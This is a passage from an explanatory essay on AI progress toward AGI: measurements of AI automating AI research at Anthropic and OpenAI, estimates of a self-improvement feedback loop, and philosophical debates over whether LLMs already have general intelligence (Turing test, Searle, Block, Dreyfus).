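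The table also assumes that the supply of chips never grows. Companies keep buying more, so they can make rapid progress with r well below 1. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that a loop can also become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress speed up. If companies share their improvements, the whole field can pass the threshold even when no single company has. Fast progress is therefore weak evidence about r, and researchers need information from inside the companies.

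### Measurements from inside the companies

Anthropic has published the most on this. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic counted only the lines in production that it could trace to Claude, so the figure is probably a slight underestimate. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic accepts that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

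It also asked 130 research staff in March how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and there are good reasons to agree. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of an earlier Anthropic report, cites METR's research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. In METR's early 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. Models have improved a lot since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

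Some of Anthropic's tests don't depend on anyone's impressions. In one, it asks each new Claude model to make a small AI training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original program was, so nobody should expect real training runs to become 52 times faster.

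Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone down a wrong path, and asked various models to suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged the answers. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is evidence that the models' judgement has improved, but it doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

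In September Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index. Its scale, devised by Epoch AI, runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human involved), according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of it was at AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based these figures on internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to rate the work.

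Claude's share of the work doesn't show how much faster development is going, because staff also give it jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, it made more than 800 fixes to a class of software errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Work like this increases Claude's share without bringing the next model four years closer. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments reconsider their longer forecasts once AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Anthropic is either halfway to that point or well past it, depending on whether "collaborates" counts as substantial automation.

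OpenAI's main claim, announced on 6 September, is that by its own measurements it has built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people still had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. In October the agents still failed at most tasks of that length. A system with this record could save a researcher a lot of time, but would need close supervision.

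### Estimating the strength of the loop

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists led by a researcher at METR, have tried to work out whether r is above 1. They break the loop into three links.

The first link runs from research effort to better algorithms. Each year, researchers have cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability to about a third, while the people and chips devoted to research have roughly tripled. So each doubling of effort has produced about one doubling of algorithmic efficiency. The next link runs from algorithms to ability. On Epoch's capability index, a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The last link, from ability back to research effort, is the hardest to measure. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double the amount of research, so each point must add about 15%.

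They estimate that each point has actually added about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. The estimate assumes that the help has since grown to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. That makes r about 0.56, so doubling research effort produces a little over half a doubling in return. If the gain is only twofold, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, each point adds about 4% and r is below 0.3.

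But this is an average over more than a year, and the effect of each point has probably been rising. A slightly better model is little use to a researcher until it can finish whole tasks, and then it can suddenly save days. If the entire fourfold gain had come from the last nine of those 16 points, r would already have reached 1. Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, though their result is a good reason to doubt that one was under way when they wrote.

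Later evidence is mixed. Anthropic's assessment had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress, whereas METR reported one in November. A doubling could occur without r being above 1, because Anthropic's spending was also growing fast. Ramez Naam found slow growth in OpenAI's data at 80% reliability, which is evidence against a strong feedback loop, although growth was faster at lower success rates.

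### The work that AI does not speed up

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and AI makes 80 of them go ten times faster. Those 80 hours shrink to 8 and the other 20 don't change, so the project takes 28 hours, about 3.6 times faster than before. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 hours, so it could be at most five times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it, because its engineers now merge so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

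Developers can reply that the slow part won't stay at 20%. If AI took over all but five of the 100 hours, again at ten times the speed, the project would run about seven times faster. The speedup therefore depends heavily on what the remaining work is. Some of it is waiting for computers. According to one estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A smarter researcher may learn more from each experiment but still has to wait for the results.

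The rest is largely judgement, which Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They found two teams with unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 each team's research question, six days, $3,000 worth of model use, and separate computing power for experiments. A member of the original team then reviewed the agent's paper as if for the conference.

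Both reviewers rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the teams' own first ideas, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One tried a few ways of detecting changed data, failed, and concluded that no such method could work. AI reviewers kept telling the agents that their drafts weren't good enough, but the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Both agents stopped with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

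The engineering went much better. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem by themselves, although almost all the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get hopelessly stuck. A second trial of one question, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar results.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. But the reviews are published, and the faults they describe, such as hand-picked data and conclusions that don't follow, are hard to attribute to bias. A more important limitation is that the team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company restricts what that model can do in AI research.

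Anthropic's agents did much better on a different research problem, how to use a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between poor and ideal supervision in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, so the agents could always measure their progress. The method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Agents seem to be much better at research when they have a score to improve than when they have to decide what would count as an answer.

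Anthropic argues that AI progress depends rather little on open-ended research. It says that big new ideas arrive years apart, and that in between researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks, and fix it. Kirgis and colleagues accept that open-ended research may not be essential to faster progress. Anthropic's argument is strong if the aim is better versions of present models, but weaker if AGI needs something new, such as continual learning, which Demis Hassabis lists among the unsolved problems. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms, programming and mathematics while its other abilities lag behind. Even a spectacular acceleration of this kind could fall short of AGI under most definitions, though it could also lead to AGI if AI found an algorithm for continual learning.

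### AI as a normal technology

The best-known case against rapid change is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists who also worked on the NeurIPS experiment. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades. They distinguish three stages: inventing new AI methods, developing products that use them, and adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. They argue that each stage has its own limits on speed, and that adoption is the slowest.

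Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electric motor. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with a big electric motor. The large gains came some 40 years later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and trained their workers around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar delay with AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They describe a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. They also argue that counting users exaggerates adoption. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours involved it.

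Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that adoption was already unusually fast, because professionals such as doctors were using chatbots without waiting for their institutions. In a 2026 survey of over 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not changed their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Widespread use has evidently not yet led many firms to reorganise their work.

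But slow adoption elsewhere doesn't prevent a developer from using its own models. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August, and it didn't need approval from a hospital or regulator to use them. If r rose above 1, AI could improve enormously inside a few companies while most offices stayed the same. Slow adoption would delay the effects of AGI more than its development.

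Narayanan and Kapoor have since accepted much of this. In November 2025 they published a joint essay with members of the AI Futures Project, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, and that strong AGI developed and deployed in the near future would not be normal. They still disagreed about how likely strong AGI was in the near future. So the pace of adoption cannot settle the dispute over AGI, which again depends on how much AI speeds up its own development inside the companies.

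Anthropic concedes that even an AI that fully improved itself would have to wait decades to learn what a drug does over decades of use. It says such bottlenecks would limit how quickly most people felt change.

Adoption also affects invention because developers need revenue, or investors who expect it, to buy chips for the next round of experiments. Cunningham and colleagues argue that if progress still requires more computing power, even minor obstacles to selling AI will slow research. They add that local opposition cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

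## The argument that AGI is already here

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that today's models are already AGI, whereas people who forecast its arrival in two years, or in twenty, assume they are not. The comment, subtitled "The evidence is clear", appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, seven months before OpenAI launched Astra. Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks are philosophers, Mikhail Belkin studies the theory of machine learning, and Leon Bergen is a linguist and computer scientist. All four are academics, so companies with models or chips to sell are not the only ones claiming that AGI has arrived.

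Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig made the same claim in 2023 in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, comparing LLMs to ENIAC, a 1945 computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but it could run many kinds of program, and people now regard it as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expect people to look back on LLMs in the same way. Chen and colleagues use a stricter standard, which requires good performance as well as generality.

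### The argument and its evidence

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Their argument then has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People infer that other people have general intelligence from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
2. The same standard should apply to machines.
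3. The best current LLMs meet that standard.
4. Therefore the best current LLMs have general intelligence.

The first two premises are close to the authors' own words. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the comment at length, including where they say that we infer other people's understanding from "behaviour, conversation and problem-solving", and that the same applies to artificial systems.

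Chen and colleagues offer three tiers of evidence for the third premise, which Erika Johnson describes for UC San Diego, where the four developed their argument. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues say the best LLMs have reached the first two tiers, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. The mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in the autumn might count towards the superhuman tier, though only in one field.

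The authors also say that general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every subject, a human way of thinking, or superintelligence. Nobody is perfect or has mastered every subject, so requiring either would rule out people too.

The third premise is weaker than the tiers suggest, because olympiads and doctoral problems cover only a small part of "almost all cognitive tasks". The best agent on the Remote Labor Index failed more than five in six freelance projects. Chen and colleagues could answer that an ordinary person would also fail most of those projects, since hardly anyone is an animator, an architect and a composer at once. That answer doesn't work for lasting memory, on which GPT-5 scored zero and nearly everyone does well. In a comment on Daily Nous, David Duffy compares LLMs to people with neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which severely damages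 memory, and says that people with such deficits can still be generally intelligent. He is probably right about the patients, but many of them cannot hold a job. A system could therefore be generally intelligent in this sense and still be unable to do most economically valuable work, which OpenAI's charter requires of AGI.

### Bodies, goals and mistakes

Much of the comment gives short answers to familiar objections, such as that LLMs have no bodies. Chen and colleagues reply that people would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. They regard the demand for a body as a bias in favour of humans. But they define general intelligence by what humans can do, as Daniel Story points out on Daily Nous, and some of that involves controlling a body. They could restrict the definition to tasks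 that a person can do through text, but that would make AGI a smaller achievement. Whether a system needs a body to learn the other things people know is a separate question about performance.

LLMs also don't set their own goals, and even coding agents usually start work only when a user gives them a task. Chen and colleagues compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a system that answers accurately but only when asked. A contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on a philosophy blog, finds this comparison inadequate. The contributor argues that in a truly unfamiliar situation nobody has specified the task, so a general intelligence would have to work out what was worth doing. If the user always does that part, the general intelligence belongs to the user. Another contributor replies that models already set themselves subgoals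 and return to them when a strategy fails, and that companies avoid giving models their own goals because this would make them unpredictable. The lack of agency may therefore be a design choice rather than a limit of the technology. But if generality does require agency, today's models aren't AGI, even if developers could add agency later.

Another objection is that LLMs lack a world model, an internal representation of how things are and how they would change. Chen and colleagues answer that having one takes "only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed". This defines a world model by the answers it produces. Ali Hasan notes on Daily Nous that John Searle's Chinese room argument directly challenges this definition, and that Chen and colleagues do not address the argument in their reply to the objection.

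They say that hallucination is becoming less common, and that people also have false memories and often assert them with confidence. Elisa Freschi replies that models make quite different kinds of mistakes from people, which the word "hallucination" hides. Another commenter adds that a philosophy professor can usually say roughly where her knowledge runs out. These are good reasons to trust models less than their fluency might lead us to, but weaker reasons to deny that they are intelligent.

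The last of these objections is that children learn concepts from a few examples, while LLMs need enormous amounts of text. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a year. Under François Chollet's definition, the faster learner in almost the same example is more intelligent. A new test result would not settle whether intelligence is the skill or the rate of acquiring it.

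### Turing's game and its modern results

The lowest tier is named after a test that Alan Turing described in his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, and replaced it with a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer an interrogator's typed questions. The man tries to pass as the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the version most researchers use now, a machine and a person both try to convince the interrogator that they are human.

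Turing expected critics to object that a machine might produce the right words without understanding them. He answered that nobody can check another person's understanding from the inside either, and that people avoid the problem through "the polite convention that everyone thinks". The first two premises of the *Nature* comment extend this convention to machines.

The comment cites a March 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, who are also at UC San Diego (this Bergen is not the comment's co-author). The peer-reviewed version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), came out in May 2026. For their first two experiments, Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students and 158 paid online participants. Each played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator had five minutes to exchange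 messages with a person and a machine on a split screen, and then chose which was the person.

All the LLMs had instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with some background such as recent news. Some also had a persona to play, an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human. Random guessing would give 50%.

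| System | With persona | Without persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | Not tested | 21% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | Not applicable | 23% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 was judged to be human more often than the real people were. Without it, the model lost most of its games and did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group of participants. Interrogators were still often fooled when they had more time. Dolan (2026) reports in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that in a third experiment, with 205 new participants and 15-minute conversations, interrogators picked GPT-5 with a persona as the human 59% of the time and ELIZA 17%.

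Turing had made a more modest forecast. He expected that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. Interrogators identified GPT-4.5 without a persona about 64% of the time. That result met Turing's forecast, although the model failed the test by the usual standard of 50%.

The conversations rarely tested the abilities in the comment's expert tier. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%. They often based their verdicts on things like typing errors and whether the conversation flowed. Turing seems to have foreseen this. In his sample dialogue, a witness asked to add 34,957 and 70,764 pauses for about 30 seconds and gives an answer that is 100 too low. Benjamin Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures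 "humanlikeness". He also said that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. The researchers did that work beforehand by trying five prompts on seven models and choosing the combinations that did best.

A machine can also pass because the judges are bad at judging. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) separated this possibility from the possibility that human and machine text really are alike. People and GPT models explained short stories about deception, irony and misunderstanding. Other people and models then read a human and a machine answer to the same story and said which was which. On a scale where zero means guessing, people scored 0.77 when asked to find GPT-5's answer and 0.27 when asked to find the person's. GPT-5 scored about 2 in both cases. A simple statistical model using features such as punctuation and typing errors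 could tell the two sources apart 92.5% of the time, so the texts differed in ways that most people missed.

If the Turing test is weak evidence, Chen and colleagues' argument is only slightly weaker, because the test supports only their lowest tier. Zhao and colleagues' result doesn't weaken the argument much either, because a model that can be identified by its overly careful punctuation is not less intelligent for that reason. The deeper objection would apply even if the judge were perfect.

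### The Chinese room and the look-up table

John Searle published the Chinese room argument in 1980, in "Minds, Brains, and Programs". Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in a story in Chinese and some questions about it. The rule book tells him which symbols to pass back, based only on the shapes of the symbols. If the rules are good enough, his answers look like a native speaker's, but he does not understand the story or even know that it is a story. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, because the man runs the program without understanding Chinese. He argued that a program works on the form of symbols (syntax), and that form alone does not supply their meaning (semantics).

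Searle regarded people as biological machines that think, and accepted that an artificial machine with the same causal powers as a brain might think too. He argued against the idea that the right program would be enough by itself for thinking.

A year later, in "Psychologism and Behaviorism", Ned Block described a machine that hardly computes. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation that could take place within, say, an hour. When the judge types a first remark, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with that remark and prints the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine would pass a Turing test of that length. Block compared its intelligence to a toaster's, and credited the intelligence in its answers to the programmers who wrote them.

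Nobody could build Block's machine. If a judge could say any of 10,000 sensible things at each turn, a table covering 20 turns would need 10^80 entries, about one for every atom in the observable universe. Block knew this, and his argument doesn't depend on building it. He argues that if an unintelligent machine could give all the right answers, even in principle, intelligence does not consist of giving the right answers.

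### Functionalist answers

Functionalists hold that something is a belief or a pain because of what it does, whatever it is made of. The belief that it is raining, for example, is roughly the state that seeing a wet street produces and that leads someone who wants to stay dry to pick up an umbrella. Chen and colleagues adopt this view when they call intelligence "a functional property that can be realized in different substrates" (quoted in Feser 2026, *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*).

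Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, describes functionalism as the assumption that a machine that consistently behaves as if it were intelligent is intelligent. This is closer to behaviourism, the view that having a mind just means behaving, or tending to behave, in certain ways. Functionalists also care about how a system gets from the question to the answer. In Block's table, each reply is stored as a separate entry, and nothing functions as a belief, which would combine with other beliefs and wishes to produce many different replies. A functionalist can therefore agree with Block that the table is not intelligent. Block argued that intelligence depends on how a system processes information, a view that allows for intelligent machines.

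Searle's argument is harder for functionalists to answer, because the man in the room can carry out any program they choose. Their most common reply is that he is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and the symbols. The whole system might understand Chinese even if the man does not, just as a Chinese speaker understands Chinese although none of her neurons does. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rule book and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't know what any of the symbols meant.

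Functionalists can respond that this man would have two barely connected sets of abilities. He could answer questions about the story perfectly in Chinese but would have no idea what to say if asked in English. When he sincerely says in English that he understands nothing, he is describing only what he can access through his English-speaking abilities, so his report is poor evidence about the rest.

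Another reply puts the program in a robot with cameras and limbs, so that the symbol for "hamburger" has some connection to hamburgers. Searle answered that the cameras would just send in more symbols. But a brain also receives only electrical signals from the eyes, so he has to explain why those signals can acquire meaning and the robot's cannot. He says that understanding comes from the brain's biology, and that simulating a process doesn't reproduce it, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. Functionalists respond that a simulated calculation does produce a real sum. Neither thought experiment settles whether understanding is more like rain or arithmetic in this respect.

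On a functionalist view, whether LLMs are intelligent depends partly on what goes on inside them. A contributor to Leiter Reports points to research on this, including Anthropic's work on "induction heads", which are parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. If a text mentions a Dr Vorple Zant, a model with induction heads will predict "Zant" the next time "Vorple" appears, even if neither name was in its training data. It applies a general rule to new material, which a look-up table cannot do. The same contributor cites evidence for and against the idea that models build systematic representations of the world. LLMs evidently have some of the internal organisation that functionalists look for, but functionalists don't agree on how much is enough for intelligence.

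This is awkward for Chen and colleagues, who call intelligence a functional property but whose first premise is about judging it without looking inside the system. If they mean that intelligent behaviour is the same thing as intelligence, Block's table refutes them. Their case is much better if they mean that behaviour is good evidence of intelligence, but then everything else we know about the system is relevant too.

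### Knowing where an answer came from

The philosopher Tim Maudlin disputes this step of the argument in a reply on Daily Nous. He says shoppers can usually tell at a glance that something in a grocery was grown, but a glance would no longer be enough if they learned that many people had been working hard to make imitation fruit. In the same way, we infer intelligence from someone's conversation partly because we know that a human brain produced it. An LLM did not grow up or go to school, and a large team of engineers built it to produce text like ours. Maudlin denies that taking this into account is bias. He would credit a silicon-based alien with intelligence more readily than an LLM, because the alien would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did.

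Maudlin's reply weakens the second premise, because the same standard of evidence can support different conclusions about the same behaviour when we know different things about its origin. But he also says LLMs prove that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being bigger than the universe. This assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. A model that fits in a data centre cannot store a reply to every possible conversation, so it has to construct its replies. The question is whether it does so in a way that deserves to be called thinking.

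Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, argues that the known mechanism that generates LLMs' behaviour is enough to explain it, so we do not need to infer intelligence. To establish AGI, he would want evidence that the mechanism alone cannot fully account for what a system does. No machine could meet this standard, because every machine works by some mechanism, and people would fail it too if neuroscientists ever explained the brain completely. Vannacci also overstates what anyone knows about LLMs. Engineers understand the training procedure and the arithmetic, but Leon Bergen told Erika Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful".

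Edward Feser, a philosopher, objects that Chen and colleagues never say what intelligence is. Defining it as the ability to do cognitive tasks is circular, he argues, if "cognitive" just means "requiring intelligence". He says the definition is also too broad to separate intelligence from imitation. He compares them to a miner who defines gold as a yellow metal and then announces that his pyrite is gold. He also argues that skill at mathematics or language is a result of intelligence rather than its essence. In his own account, intelligence consists of forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions, and reasoning logically from one proposition to another.

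The comparison with gold also helps the other side. People could tell gold from pyrite by its weight or resistance to acid long before anyone knew what made it gold. Feser thinks no test of behaviour can identify intelligence in this way. He compares AI to stage magic. We know that a magician's methods are ordinary, however good the show, and computers likewise respond only to the physical properties of symbols, never to their meaning. But a neuron also responds only to physical and chemical signals. If that rules out understanding in a computer, it seems to rule it out in a brain too, unless the human mind is more than the brain. Feser believes it is, on grounds that belong with religious arguments about the soul. People who don't share that belief need another reason why the argument applies to computers but not to brains.

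Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at Cambridge, has a more practical complaint. Intelligent conversation from a machine would have been surprising in Turing's time, but companies now train models to produce it. He calls it circular to build and evaluate a system with the same tests, and prefers to say that a model that passes the bar exam behaves "as if" it knows the law. This is a strong objection to the Turing test, in which the instructions tell the model to pass. It is weaker where correctness doesn't depend on human impressions. Salvaggio accepts that code either runs or doesn't, and that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. The same goes for a proof that a computer has checked. Students also prepare for the exams they are judged on, and what matters is whether they can use the knowledge afterwards.

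### Approximation and intelligence

Quattrociocchi and colleagues, including Gary Marcus, replied to the comment in *Nature* and published a longer version online. They say that Chen and colleagues mistake increasingly good statistical approximations of intelligence for intelligence itself. One of their examples is a 1964 experiment in which psychologists trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people from photographs without. The pigeons could also sort pictures they had never seen, but this did not show that they could reason flexibly about people, because similar behaviour can come from very different processes.

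For example, in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5 was much better than people at spotting machine-written answers, but its explanations only partly matched the features that predicted its choices. People were comparatively better at saying what had guided them.

Still, a different process isn't necessarily a worse one. A chess program chooses its moves differently from a grandmaster and plays better chess. To support their conclusion, Quattrociocchi and colleagues need to identify something the approximation cannot do. They do say that LLMs lack persistent goals, struggle with long chains of reasoning, and depend on people to set up their tasks and correct their mistakes. They also say that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, and that claims of its arrival rely on a weaker meaning.

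Part of their reply is already dated. They discounted AI's solutions to some open mathematical problems as mostly fast searching and recombining of known techniques, and said some of those problems had stayed open because few people had tried them. That wasn't true of Yang–Mills, although Edward Witten thinks the result builds on earlier methods. Their point that AI depends on people has held up better, judging by the rejected AI-written papers and the failed freelance projects.

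### What depends on the answer

Even if everyone agreed on what LLMs could and could not do, Feser would still say that they only simulate intelligence. Readers of his post asked whether there was any task that computers would never manage because it requires real intelligence. He sets no such limit in the post. He allows that more data or better algorithms might remove the slips that give AI away, but says that the result would be a more convincing simulation. Searle's argument doesn't limit performance either, since the man in his room answers every question correctly. AI could still take most office jobs or make important discoveries even if both are right about understanding.

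Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that LLMs only approximate intelligence. If they are right, LLMs should keep failing when conditions change or the evidence is thin. Models that became reliable in open-ended work would count against the theory.

The legal philosopher Brian Leiter makes another testable claim, writing on Leiter Reports that LLMs decide cases more like law students than like judges. He thinks this is because judges sometimes decide partly on political or economic grounds that they leave out of their written opinions, so a model trained on those opinions never learns about them. He takes the difference as a sign that LLMs only mimic thinking. Another contributor objects that it shows ignorance rather than a lack of intelligence, and a third suggests that developers could train a model to reason more as judges do. If that worked, Leiter would lose his example, though he could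 still argue that the model was only a better mimic.

Even when the dispute is only about what to call these systems, the name can affect how people treat them. Salvaggio worries that people who hear that a system has general intelligence will trust it with decisions that need judgement, or take it for a companion that understands them. Others worry that people will credit the systems with too little. A contributor to Leiter Reports says that people ask about machine intelligence partly because they need to know whether machines' interests count morally. The word "intelligent" is a poor guide to whether they do, since a system might solve problems without having any experiences.

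*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the comment, finds more fault with its question than with its argument, and criticizes it for shifting from "general intelligence" to "AGI". "General intelligence" can describe an ordinary person with patchy knowledge and a bad memory, whereas developers have used "AGI" for a system that would transform the economy. Erika Johnson reports that Chen and colleagues reject reliability, speed and profitability as conditions for general intelligence. A company could therefore cite their argument to say that its model already has general intelligence, but not to promise investors that the model can replace staff.

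## Arguments that computers cannot reach general intelligence

John Searle and Edward Feser deny that computers understand anything, but neither sets a limit on what a computer can do. Other critics argue that computers cannot match human performance. Some say that skill depends on having a body, and others that mathematics cannot model a mind. Still others say that learning to behave like a person would take impossibly long, or that people can see truths no program can prove. If any of these arguments is sound, forecasts of general intelligence based on trends and test scores are wrong, however good the data are. Unlike the arguments about understanding, these have testable consequences, because each implies that machines will keep failing at something.

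### Dreyfus on skill and the body

Hubert Dreyfus began his attack in 1965 with "Alchemy and AI", a paper for RAND, and expanded it in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. He was criticising the main method of the time, in which programmers wrote down facts and rules as symbols and a program reasoned from them. He thought that AI needed at least one of four assumptions, and that all four were doubtful:

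- The brain works with on-off signals, like a digital computer.
- The mind works by applying rules to pieces of information.
- Formal rules can express all knowledge.
- The world consists of independent facts that symbols can represent one by one.

By the early 1970s, few researchers still held the assumption about the brain, so the argument was mostly about rules. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Dreyfus and his brother Stuart describe how people learn a skill. A new driver changes gear at the speed the instructor recommends, but an experienced driver does it by feel and may be unable to state any rule. Rules also need interpreting. "Pass the salt when someone asks for it" doesn't apply if the person asking is a toddler or an actor in a play, and each exception has further exceptions. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because they have bodies, needs and a culture, which give them a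 background of know-how and a sense of what matters. Nobody has written that background down, and he argued that nobody could, so a program made of facts and rules would never have it.

Alan Turing had already answered arguments of this kind in 1950. Even if people can't state rules for their behaviour, laws may still govern it, and no amount of searching could prove otherwise. Those laws might describe neurons, in which case a computer that followed them could behave sensibly at dinner without containing any rule about dinner.

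A neural network learns to recognise faces from examples, without anyone writing rules for the task, so Dreyfus's case against written rules doesn't apply to it. He was largely right about the method he attacked, since most researchers have given up on reaching general intelligence with hand-written rules.

By 1992 Dreyfus accepted that networks could capture some of the tendencies and attitudes he considered essential to expertise. But he and his brother had argued in 1988 that a network would generalise from examples as people do only if it shared their needs and emotions and had something like a human body. This argument doesn't show that AI can't meet those conditions.

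LLMs make even that condition doubtful, because they learn from text written by people with bodies. The text contains enough of the background for a model to explain when not to pass the salt. GPT-6 Astra also worked out what mattered in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 without instructions, which is close to what Dreyfus thought machines couldn't do. He might have replied, as he did when Deep Blue won at chess, that the machine had succeeded only in a domain isolated from the rest of human life.

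Dreyfus's account fits the failures in open-ended work better. The AI that ran a shop in San Francisco approved every request for leave, apparently without a sense of what a shop needs. People also keep improving a skill as they practise it, while a model's weights normally stay fixed after training. But these limits apply to the systems of 2026. If developers found a way for models to keep learning, or trained them in robots, they would meet Dreyfus's condition rather than refute him.

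### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, object to learning machines as much as to written rules. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, call AGI impossible "for mathematical reasons", and they answer their critics in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). Their argument has four steps:

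1. Human intelligence is an ability of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
3. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
4. Therefore no computer can reproduce human intelligence.

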